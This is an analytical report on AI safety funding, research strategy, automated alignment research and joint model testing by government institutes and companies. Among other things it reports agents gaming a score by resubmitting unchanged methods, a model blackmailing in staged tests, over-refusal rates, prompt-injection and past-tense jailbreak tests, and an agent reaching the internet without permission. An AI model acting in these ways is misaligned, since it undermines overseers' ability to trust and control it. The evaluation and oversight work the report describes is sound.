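Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, increasingly looks for gaps to fill instead of waiting for applications. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written by a member of its staff, describes how the team identifies important work that nobody is doing, recruits a founder and helps them set up an organisation. The team wants new groups to produce a credible scorecard of AI companies, audit developers and build technology for verifying international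 agreements. This approach takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, so Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls to free up staff time.

A funder that closes an open call loses a source of ideas it hasn't thought of. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, acknowledges this danger in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder believes it has all the answers and treats its grantees much like subcontractors.

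### When one funder dominates

The figures in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of philanthropic funders, add up to about $554 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving gave $400 million of that, or about 72%. For 2026, the digest forecasts $1 billion from Coefficient Giving out of roughly $1.8 billion, or 56%.

These shares are rough because some grants count twice when funders give to each other, and the totals leave out most government money and everything companies spend on their own safety teams. The 2026 figure is especially uncertain, since Berger wrote in March that Coefficient Giving's AI grants might not increase dramatically. If those grants stayed at $400 million and every other funder met the forecast, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 34%.

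When one funder provides most of the money, its mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving admits in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it was slow to recognise how much improvements in AI models had increased the value of technical safety research. The smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting such work. Coefficient Giving then increased its technical grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, a rise far larger than the Alignment Project's total budget.

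Other gaps come from one donor's preferences. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, declines some grants that Coefficient Giving thinks are excellent, and it may not want to fund certain conservative policy groups. Coefficient Giving says it can usually direct outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. It wants to attract those donors, so its estimate may be too high. If the estimate is even roughly right, the field is missing some very good projects because one foundation doesn't want to fund them.

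However, new donors may not bring new opinions. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 of them, so its influence is larger than its share of the money. It is also the main funder of Transformer, the news outlet whose article *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the Alignment Project's budget with Open Philanthropy's.

### The proposal for a central plan

Some people in the field think funders and researchers need a common plan. BlueDot Impact argues for better coordination across AI safety, partly through a good plan. *The missing piece*, a forum essay, says that technical researchers develop solutions with no route to implementation, while policy specialists write frameworks with little technical basis. It concludes that informal coordination can't solve this problem.

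Supporters of a central plan want a short public document that covers every step from research to enforcement, with more detail available under each heading. People would revise it as they learned more, and critics would ideally suggest a better plan. Each team could then ask what else would have to happen for its work to make AI safe. For example, a laboratory that had perfected a way to control misaligned models might learn from the plan that nobody was working on getting every developer to use the method.

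A central plan would be hard to carry out because nobody has the authority to impose one on companies, universities and governments, and researchers disagree about basic questions. Specialists also can't simply change fields to fill shortages, for example by moving from cryptography to lobbying. Plans also become outdated. One criticism of *Path to victory*, another overall strategy, was that it would have been a great plan in 2022.

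A bigger worry is that everyone would repeat the plan's mistakes. Supporters reply that the plan could set money aside for alternatives or recommend many different approaches. This would help, but the people writing the plan would still decide which alternatives deserved support. A map of who is doing what, and which steps nobody has taken on, would provide much of the plan's benefit without requiring everyone to accept the same strategy.

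### Dividing researchers between methods

Philosophers of science have studied how a community should divide its effort. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, begins with the theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. Almost every chemist in Europe favoured this theory in the 1770s, but by 1804 it had been abandoned. A community can therefore gain if some of its members work on an approach that most of them consider less promising.

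Suppose 20 researchers can choose between two methods for solving a safety problem. With *n* researchers working on it, the better method succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−*n*/5)), and the weaker method, with *n* researchers of its own, succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−*n*/5)). Each additional researcher helps less than the previous one, and no number of researchers can raise the better method's chance above 60%.

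If all 20 work on the better method, the chance of success is 58.9%. If 13 work on it and 7 on the other, the methods' chances are 55.5% and 22.6%. If the methods fail independently, the chance that both fail is 44.5% × 77.4%, or 34.4%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 65.6%, which no other split exceeds.

The methods may not fail independently. For example, both might work only if a model's written reasoning reveals what it will do. In the extreme case, the weaker method works only when the better one also works, so it adds nothing. The middle column shows results for a 50% chance that the methods are linked in this way.

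| Researchers on better / weaker method | Independent failures | 50% chance of a link | Certain link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 0 | 58.9% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| 15 / 5 | 65.2% | 61.1% | 57.0% |
| 13 / 7 | 65.6% | 60.6% | 55.5% |
| 10 / 10 | 64.4% | 58.1% | 51.9% |

If the chance of a link is 50%, the best split becomes 15 researchers on the better method and five on the other. If that chance exceeds about two-thirds, splitting them 13 to seven is worse than putting everyone on the better method. A funder who wants to spread its bets therefore has to ask whether its projects would fail for the same reason, since even sixty projects in different disciplines could depend on one mistaken assumption.

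Researchers can divide sensibly between methods without being assigned to them. If each one joins the method most likely to work, all 20 choose the same one. Kitcher argued that a desire for credit can produce a better result. If the people working on a successful method share the credit equally, a less crowded method becomes attractive. In this example, nobody gains by switching once 15 are on the better method and five are on the other. That split gives a 65.2% chance of success, almost as good as the best possible split.

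Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Strevens explains this rule as a way of spreading effort across research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible.

Both models make strong assumptions. The philosopher Michael Weisberg explains on a project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that he and Ryan Muldoon got very different results when they slightly weakened two of them. One of these assumptions was that scientists know what everyone else is working on. AI safety researchers don't, since even careful headcounts of the field give different totals. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, adds that rewarding only the first discoverer discourages replication, so a community may divide its effort well and still believe false results.

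In the same example, a central planner who knew the true chances would have a 65.6% chance of success, only 0.4 percentage points more than researchers pursuing credit. A planner who confused the two methods and put 13 people on the weaker one would still have a 60.4% chance. If the same planner put everyone on the weaker method, the chance would fall to 29.5%. Spreading the effort therefore protects the field against a planner's mistakes, provided the methods are independent.

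### How much to communicate

Researchers can lose this independence by watching each other too closely. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who choose between options and learn from their own and their colleagues' results. In some conditions, groups that shared fewer results were more likely to reach the right answer, though they took longer.

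For example, suppose a new safeguard works 55% of the time and the old one 50%. A laboratory that tests the new one ten times has about a 26% chance of seeing four successes or fewer. If every other laboratory hears of this result and gives up on the safeguard, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Laboratories that don't hear of it may keep testing and discover that the new safeguard is better.

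Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the numbers in such models and found that the benefit of less communication often disappeared. The benefit appears mainly when learning is hard, for instance because the options are nearly equal and each scientist collects little data. They call reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation", since real communities can rarely tell whether they are in that situation.

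Their advice fits AI safety well. Keeping results secret would also hide failed experiments and security warnings. A funder can get most of the benefit Zollman describes by letting teams share everything while paying some to continue with an approach after disappointing early results.

### Waste, insurance and replication

In the example, the 20th researcher on the better method raises the chance of success by only 0.24 percentage points, but could raise it by 2.2 points by starting work on the other method. Parallel work is mostly waste when another team joins a crowded approach, does the same thing as the others, and never compares its results with anyone's.

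Funding a second team to work on the same problem is insurance when the two teams could fail for different reasons. A funder might support one group that monitors a model's written reasoning and another that examines its internal workings, because a model that learned to write misleading explanations might defeat only the first group's method. The second group may well never be needed, so a funder shouldn't count it as a failure just because the first one succeeded.

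Deliberate replication is most valuable when a company or government is about to rely on a result, for example to decide whether a safeguard is ready for release.

### Automated researchers

AI systems may make all of this much cheaper. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

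Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a method and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five public safety tests and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined. The agents then posted their results on a shared forum and tried again. They never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues kept another test hidden from them entirely.

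The leading method improved results on the hidden test for all ten problems. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

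The contest favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The scoring also penalized untested ideas heavily, since an idea that failed to improve on just one test scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should choose the tests, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

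Even so, an agent costs only about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, not counting the chips, while having one person work on an idea for eight hours costs $1,200.

Even with unlimited researchers, the better method from the earlier calculation would succeed at most 60% of the time. Working on both independent methods would raise the chance of success to 72%. The second method adds 12 percentage points in this case, compared with 6.7 when there are 20 researchers. A funder with plenty of automated labour should therefore care more about finding methods that fail for different reasons.

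The agents didn't provide much of that variety on their own. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, and on power-seeking 95% did. Asking for novelty helped somewhat. When a second AI system rejected unoriginal proposals, the winning methods became more original than the human ideas. In a separate behavioural audit, the more original method did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery.

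Sharing results seems to have helped the agents. They closed 23.3% of the gap between the original model's flattery score and a perfect one when they had the forum, and 17.1% when they didn't. This is only weak support for Rosenstock and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues ran each version once. Their agents also got feedback within hours, and communication may be riskier when a bad early result takes a year to correct.

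Checking the work may end up taking the most resources. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the study's reported methods came from these attempts. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so an error it tends to overlook could pass every check.

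*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, explains why this matters even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check. Automated researchers could produce convincing work with a systematic error that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer might then release a dangerous model, believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such research, because they studied only problems with existing tests.

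They also tried the approach on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent had spent about 60 hours improving the model's results on that same audit, which covered only the ten chosen problems. The score may therefore overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere. A funder could use some of the money saved on research to pay for independent checks of such results, by human researchers or by agents built on another company's model.

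## Government institutes: joint testing across countries

AI safety institutes let governments check AI models themselves instead of relying on what developers tell them. An international network has coordinated this work since November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. American politics may also have influenced the decision. The US had already dropped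 "safety" from the name of its own institute, now CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026).

The network has published three joint testing exercises. Their main purpose was to compare testing methods, so it mattered little that some tests were easy for current models.

### One model, three institutes

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes some questions the text doesn't answer to check whether the model invents a reply. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the scores.

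| Institute | Maths (% correct) | Reading (F1 score) | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, no examples |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

On the maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, but their initial scores differed by 6.5 percentage points. The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the limit on how much the model could write and to the way the software picked the final answer out of the text. For example, a model that reaches the limit while it is still reasoning never gives an answer, so the software marks the question wrong.

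This fault could have changed a company's legal duties if the three countries had already agreed to require extra safeguards for any model that scored 95% or higher. On the first results, the developer would have needed the safeguards in the US but not in Britain or Singapore. After the correction, it would have needed them in Singapore too, but still not in Britain, where the score fell just short. Countries therefore have to agree on settings, scoring and what to do about borderline results before a common threshold can work.

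The F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it includes). The reading scores differed because the institutes deliberately wrote different instructions, and the American team spent extra time improving its own. The British score shows how the model responds to a plain request, while the American score is closer to the best the model can do. A test of whether a model can help hackers should usually aim for the model's best performance, since hackers will refine their prompts too.

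### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes how members prepared 6,000 translated prompts to test whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, still worked in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests, an AI model graded the answers, and each institute checked the grades in the languages its experts knew.

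The automated grades looked fairly similar across languages, but the human reviewers found errors in them, especially in Telugu and Farsi. An institute with no Telugu speaker could easily have missed the problem. The reviewers' judgements were also partly subjective, despite detailed grading guidance.

Britain ran the cybersecurity tests, which included 40 hacking tasks and a set of prompts from France. Members agreed on the prompts in advance and used Inspect, AISI's free testing software. This made the results quicker to compare than in the first exercise.

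### Agents

In the third exercise, in July 2025, the institutes tested AI agents. In the part led by Singapore, agents received simulated tools and tasks in nine languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. Some were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. In the rest, the agent had to notice a risk on its own, such as a password in one of the tweets it was supposed to post.

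France and Kenya contributed tasks, and six institutes translated them and graded the results. Translating the tools was harder than translating the tasks because tools are code, and programmers in many countries write parts of their code in English. The institutes decided to follow normal coding practice in each language where they could.

In the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, the agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in the earlier tests of conversation. The pass rate reflects competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail without doing harm. Seah and colleagues also counted it as a failure if an agent refused a harmless task, or if it couldn't work the tools in a task that contained a risk it was meant to notice.

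Two other AI models graded the agents and disagreed with the human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages they were too lenient. If all of a grader's errors were lenient, a 23% error rate would turn a true pass rate of 40% into a measured 63%. AISI concluded that AI graders can't yet reliably replace people for this work.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests and varied the settings. One model did worse as they increased the randomness of its output, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount the agents could write, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The agents ran into software faults in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Institutes have to read the transcripts to find these faults, because they can't be seen in the final scores.

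The members completed their first guidance on good practice in July 2026, 20 months after the first exercise. It covers the choice of tests, comparable settings and scoring, and ways to bring out a model's full abilities. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says further guidance will focus particularly on agents. Guidance on agents is already urgent because agents caused the 2026 incidents.

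### Sharing the work and repeating it

Good tests take a lot of work to build and may not last long. AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated company network for models to attack. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through on the first attempt, in just over five hours (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). The attempt used about $50 worth of tokens, and AISI had planned to use the test for several months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. If all ten members built their own version, the work would take 50 months of team effort in total, and a new model might make the tests obsolete within hours.

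Smaller institutes have even more reason to divide the work. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify which decision a test will inform, then run a quick version to see whether a longer one is worthwhile.

But institutes also need to repeat some of each other's tests. If Singapore had run the maths problems alone, it could have published a score of 89.9% with no reason to doubt it. Governments may also want their own results where national security is involved. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) predicts that some uses of AI in critical infrastructure will require evaluators from the country concerned.

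A possible compromise is to repeat only some of the tests, as in the language exercise. Singapore tested all ten languages, then Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones. This can catch a fault in the common set-up with much less work than repeating everything, though it could miss an error in the eight languages that only Singapore tested.

The institutes used two testing platforms in the first exercise, but several now use the same one, Inspect. A flaw in Inspect could distort all their results in the same way, leaving no discrepancy to investigate. The network could reduce this risk by occasionally repeating an important test on different software.

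### Money and powers

AISI has far more money than CAISI. A Bloomberg column in Mint puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million (roughly $87 million) and CAISI's at $10 million, and says AISI has more than 100 technical staff. These are the columnist's figures, not official ones. The British government has since announced another £120 million for AISI in its autumn 2026 Budget, according to the trade association techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026).

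The extra money doesn't give AISI any power over companies. AISI is part of a government department, and no law lets it demand access to a model. The American institute's access also began with voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release, but the agreements weren't legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

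The US government nevertheless has influence that Britain lacks, because the leading developers are American. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but hadn't received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1.

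AISI regained its early access after 17 days. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). A British law could require companies to submit models they sell in Britain, but they might respond by releasing their newest models elsewhere first.

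### From test results to decisions

Test results can influence a company directly, though the company decides whether to act on them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, when developers still had time to fix them.

AISI also advises ministers. In a letter dated 29 November 2026, it warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety methods had serious limitations and that it had no reliable evidence they would work for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham cited the letter the next day when he called for an international agreement. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI and offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

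The Zero Energy result reached Burnham before AISI published it. It also led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their defences and disconnect systems that didn't need to be online, according to TRT Haber. Peter Haigh, an official at the centre, said the advice wasn't new but following it had become more urgent. The test had no human defenders and the models lacked their usual safeguards, so it doesn't show how often a real attack would succeed.

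Standards are a slower route. The network's guidance builds on a document from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI. NIST also runs a consortium of companies and other organisations that will write early drafts of testing standards for private standards bodies to develop. The consortium dates from 2024, but NIST hasn't published the group's goals, accomplishments or meeting records, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

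Joint testing can inform enforcement most directly in the EU, where the AI Office takes part in the exercises and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The office can use what it learns about testing when it examines a developer's evidence, but it can't simply reuse the joint results, because the network ran the exercises to study methods and hid the names of the models in the third exercise.

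Better coordination wouldn't remove every obstacle to enforcement. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of behaviours such as deception and self-preservation. None gave strong reason to think its results would hold in real use. For the most dangerous behaviours, a realistic test might itself be too risky to run. The EU's code covers loss of control, but a regulator that relied on studies like these could expect the developer to challenge them.

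### Secrecy and missing countries

AISI's staff work under strict confidentiality agreements. Companies may share more if they trust an institute to keep their secrets, but outsiders then can't check its conclusions. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators publish their aims and methods while withholding details that could help an attacker, such as test questions about biological weapons. That would let other experts judge a test's quality even if they couldn't repeat it.

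National priorities also affect how much each member contributes. The US, which remains a member of the network, helped lead the first exercise and contributed to the analysis of the second, but Seah and colleagues don't list it among the participants in the third.

China and India don't belong to the network. China's absence matters because its developers publish some of the most capable open-weight models. The AI Security Institute found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Institutes can test such models without anyone's permission, but only after their public release.

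In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) suggests linking the institutes with the UN's scientific panel on AI, which all 193 member states established. This could give countries outside the network a say in what the institutes measure. The institutes would still need an agreement with the developers or the Chinese government to get access to Chinese models before release.

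## Company safety teams: shared testing and a planned standards body

AI safety institutes usually need a developer's permission to test a model before release. Once a model is public, competitors can test it too. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and published their results on the same day in August.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

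*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with the same four models. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models so that the tests could run. They wanted to find out what a model would try to do in difficult situations, not how often such situations arise.

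In much of Anthropic's testing, a version of Claude played the user, inventing unusual settings and holding long conversations with each model. Claude also graded the results. The scores for harmful requests were averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI mostly reused tests it runs on its own models, such as attempts to trick a model into revealing a password.

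| Test | Run by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help than o3 or Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Harmless requests in extreme situations | Anthropic | o3 wrongly refused in about 4% of conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Staged chance to blackmail someone | Anthropic | o3 did so in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Perfect scores for both Claude models and o3 |
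| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time |
| 13 staged tasks that tempt a model to break rules and lie | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the two companies' models |

In the most worrying results, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with planning terrorist attacks and making bombs, often after a simple request. However, their instructions had encouraged them to cooperate, and ChatGPT's usual filters might have blocked the answers.

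The results on factual questions are easy to misread because a model can give fewer false answers simply by answering less often. On one of OpenAI's two tests, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers and differed mainly in how often they answered. A model that gets half its answers right gives 15 false answers if it attempts 30 of 100 questions, and 50 if it attempts them all. Which model is better depends on whether a false answer does more harm than no answer.

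Each company had also built its tests around its own models. Anthropic designed its blackmail scenario with Claude's known faults in mind and had to modify it for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI developed most of its 13 staged tasks to catch its own smaller models. Anthropic's software was unfamiliar to OpenAI's models, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with their tools in about 6% of conversations. Both companies therefore warned against precise comparisons.

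### What the companies learned

OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on. It found the more unusual scenarios valuable because they went beyond its own priorities. In one, a model running a city's water supply discovered that luxury hotels were getting far more water than slums and emailed journalists about it. OpenAI didn't name a serious fault in its models that its own tests had missed.

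Anthropic was less specific about what it had learned, but OpenAI reported that both Claude models were vulnerable to harmful requests phrased in the past tense, such as a question about how people used to promote racism instead of how to promote it now. OpenAI's o3 was better at resisting these requests.

The tests also revealed errors in OpenAI's own grading software. The Claude models at first seemed to resist such attacks somewhat less well than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that grading errors caused most of the difference. The software often missed a refusal when the model politely redirected the user instead of refusing bluntly, and Claude redirected users more often. A company that tests only its own models could easily overlook this kind of error.

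Neither report set a date for a second round, and it is unclear whether one has taken place. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and each team has to learn to use unfamiliar models. They thought that publishing tests for anyone to use would reach more developers with less effort.

A competitor has a strong reason to look for faults, unlike an evaluator who hopes the developer will hire it again. But when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, they tested only ones that were already public, so the results came too late to affect the original releases. Testing before release would be more useful, but it would require a company to show a rival its next product.

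### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers also cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), members must have the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a record of safety work, and a clear intention to contribute. Each member has one seat on the board. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

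The Forum is small, with revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. It manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that companies and philanthropists set up. One of the fund's grants paid for a 322-question test of practical virology, which developers and governments can use to check whether a model could help someone work with dangerous viruses.

In March 2025, all six members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

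- **Flaws**, such as a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, such as signs that a particular group is trying to steal or manipulate a model.
- **Dangerous capabilities**, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, help with weapons or act on its own.

These categories exclude prices, release plans and ways to make a model more useful to customers. The agreement also limits what a company may do with the information it receives. If OpenAI shares a new jailbreak, for example, Google may add it to its tests or train its model to resist it, but may not use it to develop a better product for reasons unrelated to safety. Without this limit, companies would be more reluctant to share anything a competitor could profit from.

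Members have used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security flaws, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026). The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) credited the exchanges with "concrete safety and security improvements". The Forum gave no figures or specific examples, so outsiders can't judge how much difference the agreement has made.

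The agreement seems broad enough to cover what one of OpenAI's teams saw in late May, when an agent reached the internet without permission. But a voluntary agreement works only if staff recognise when something they have seen might matter to another company.

The Forum wants to keep this kind of sharing separate from mandatory incident reports. If telling a competitor about a problem also created a duty to tell a regulator, companies might tell their competitors less. The Forum also argues that reporting deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis. Its members would have to follow the reporting rules, so they have an interest in lenient ones. A short first notice followed by a full report would give companies time for analysis without a delay like the one after the Medicare breach.

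### A standards body without government oversight

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Most of what is known about SAFA comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information.

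李's Chinese summary of that report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the fullest account of SAFA's proposed functions. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit independent auditors, and spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made.

The companies modelled SAFA on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. However, FINRA gets its authority from the law. Firms that trade for the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has said what powers SAFA would have. If membership is voluntary, a developer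 that dislikes a ruling could leave.

The companies originally wanted federal oversight. In July, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body with US government backing, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. 李 reports that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government acted further.

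It is unclear how SAFA would divide testing with CAISI. Some people in the group planning SAFA doubt that CAISI has the money and expertise to test increasingly complex models, and they want to add further tests. They haven't decided whether SAFA should run these itself. Extra testing would help if it covered dangers that CAISI can't test for. But if the two bodies tested for the same danger and disagreed, a developer might publicise the more favourable result. Politicians could also use SAFA as an excuse not to give CAISI more money.

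Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. But Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the information-sharing agreement, so it does cooperate with its competitors in some ways. Meta and many developers of open-weight models probably wouldn't be among the first companies SAFA assessed, which would leave a serious gap that attackers could exploit.

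By early December there was no public sign that SAFA had launched, appointed a leader or published a standard, though its target date hadn't yet passed. One person who had been involved with the Forum was sceptical of the idea, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation without solving the problem.

### Calls to slow down

SAFA's standards would affect how companies test their models, but some people in the industry also want companies to develop AI more slowly. Staff at AI companies addressed this in a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work within AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon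 Musk supported him.

Coordinating the pace could be illegal, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. To judge such an agreement, an American court would work through roughly these questions:

1. **Did the companies agree on anything?** A company can normally slow down on its own. But if several rivals each promise to slow down provided the others do, a court may treat this as an agreement.
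2. **What does the agreement limit?** Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, restrict output or divide up customers without examining their effects in detail. An agreement to delay new models could look like a restriction on output.
3. **Does it do more good than harm to competition?** Courts ask this about most other agreements, including many technical standards.
4. **Could the companies get the same benefit with a milder agreement?** If so, the agreement is harder to defend.

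AI companies might not be able to defend an agreement to limit competition by arguing that a race would be unsafe. In 1978, the US Supreme Court considered a rule by a society of professional engineers that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because antitrust law doesn't let competitors argue that competition itself is dangerous.

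Cooperation on technology can also turn into collusion. Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust and agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million, while Daimler avoided a fine because it had reported the scheme. An AI standard could do similar damage if companies agreed not to exceed it.

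The table gives a rough idea of which agreements are risky. No court has ruled on these questions for AI, and the details of an agreement could change the answer.

| Agreement | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training or delay releases until an agreed date | High | Customers wait longer for better products |
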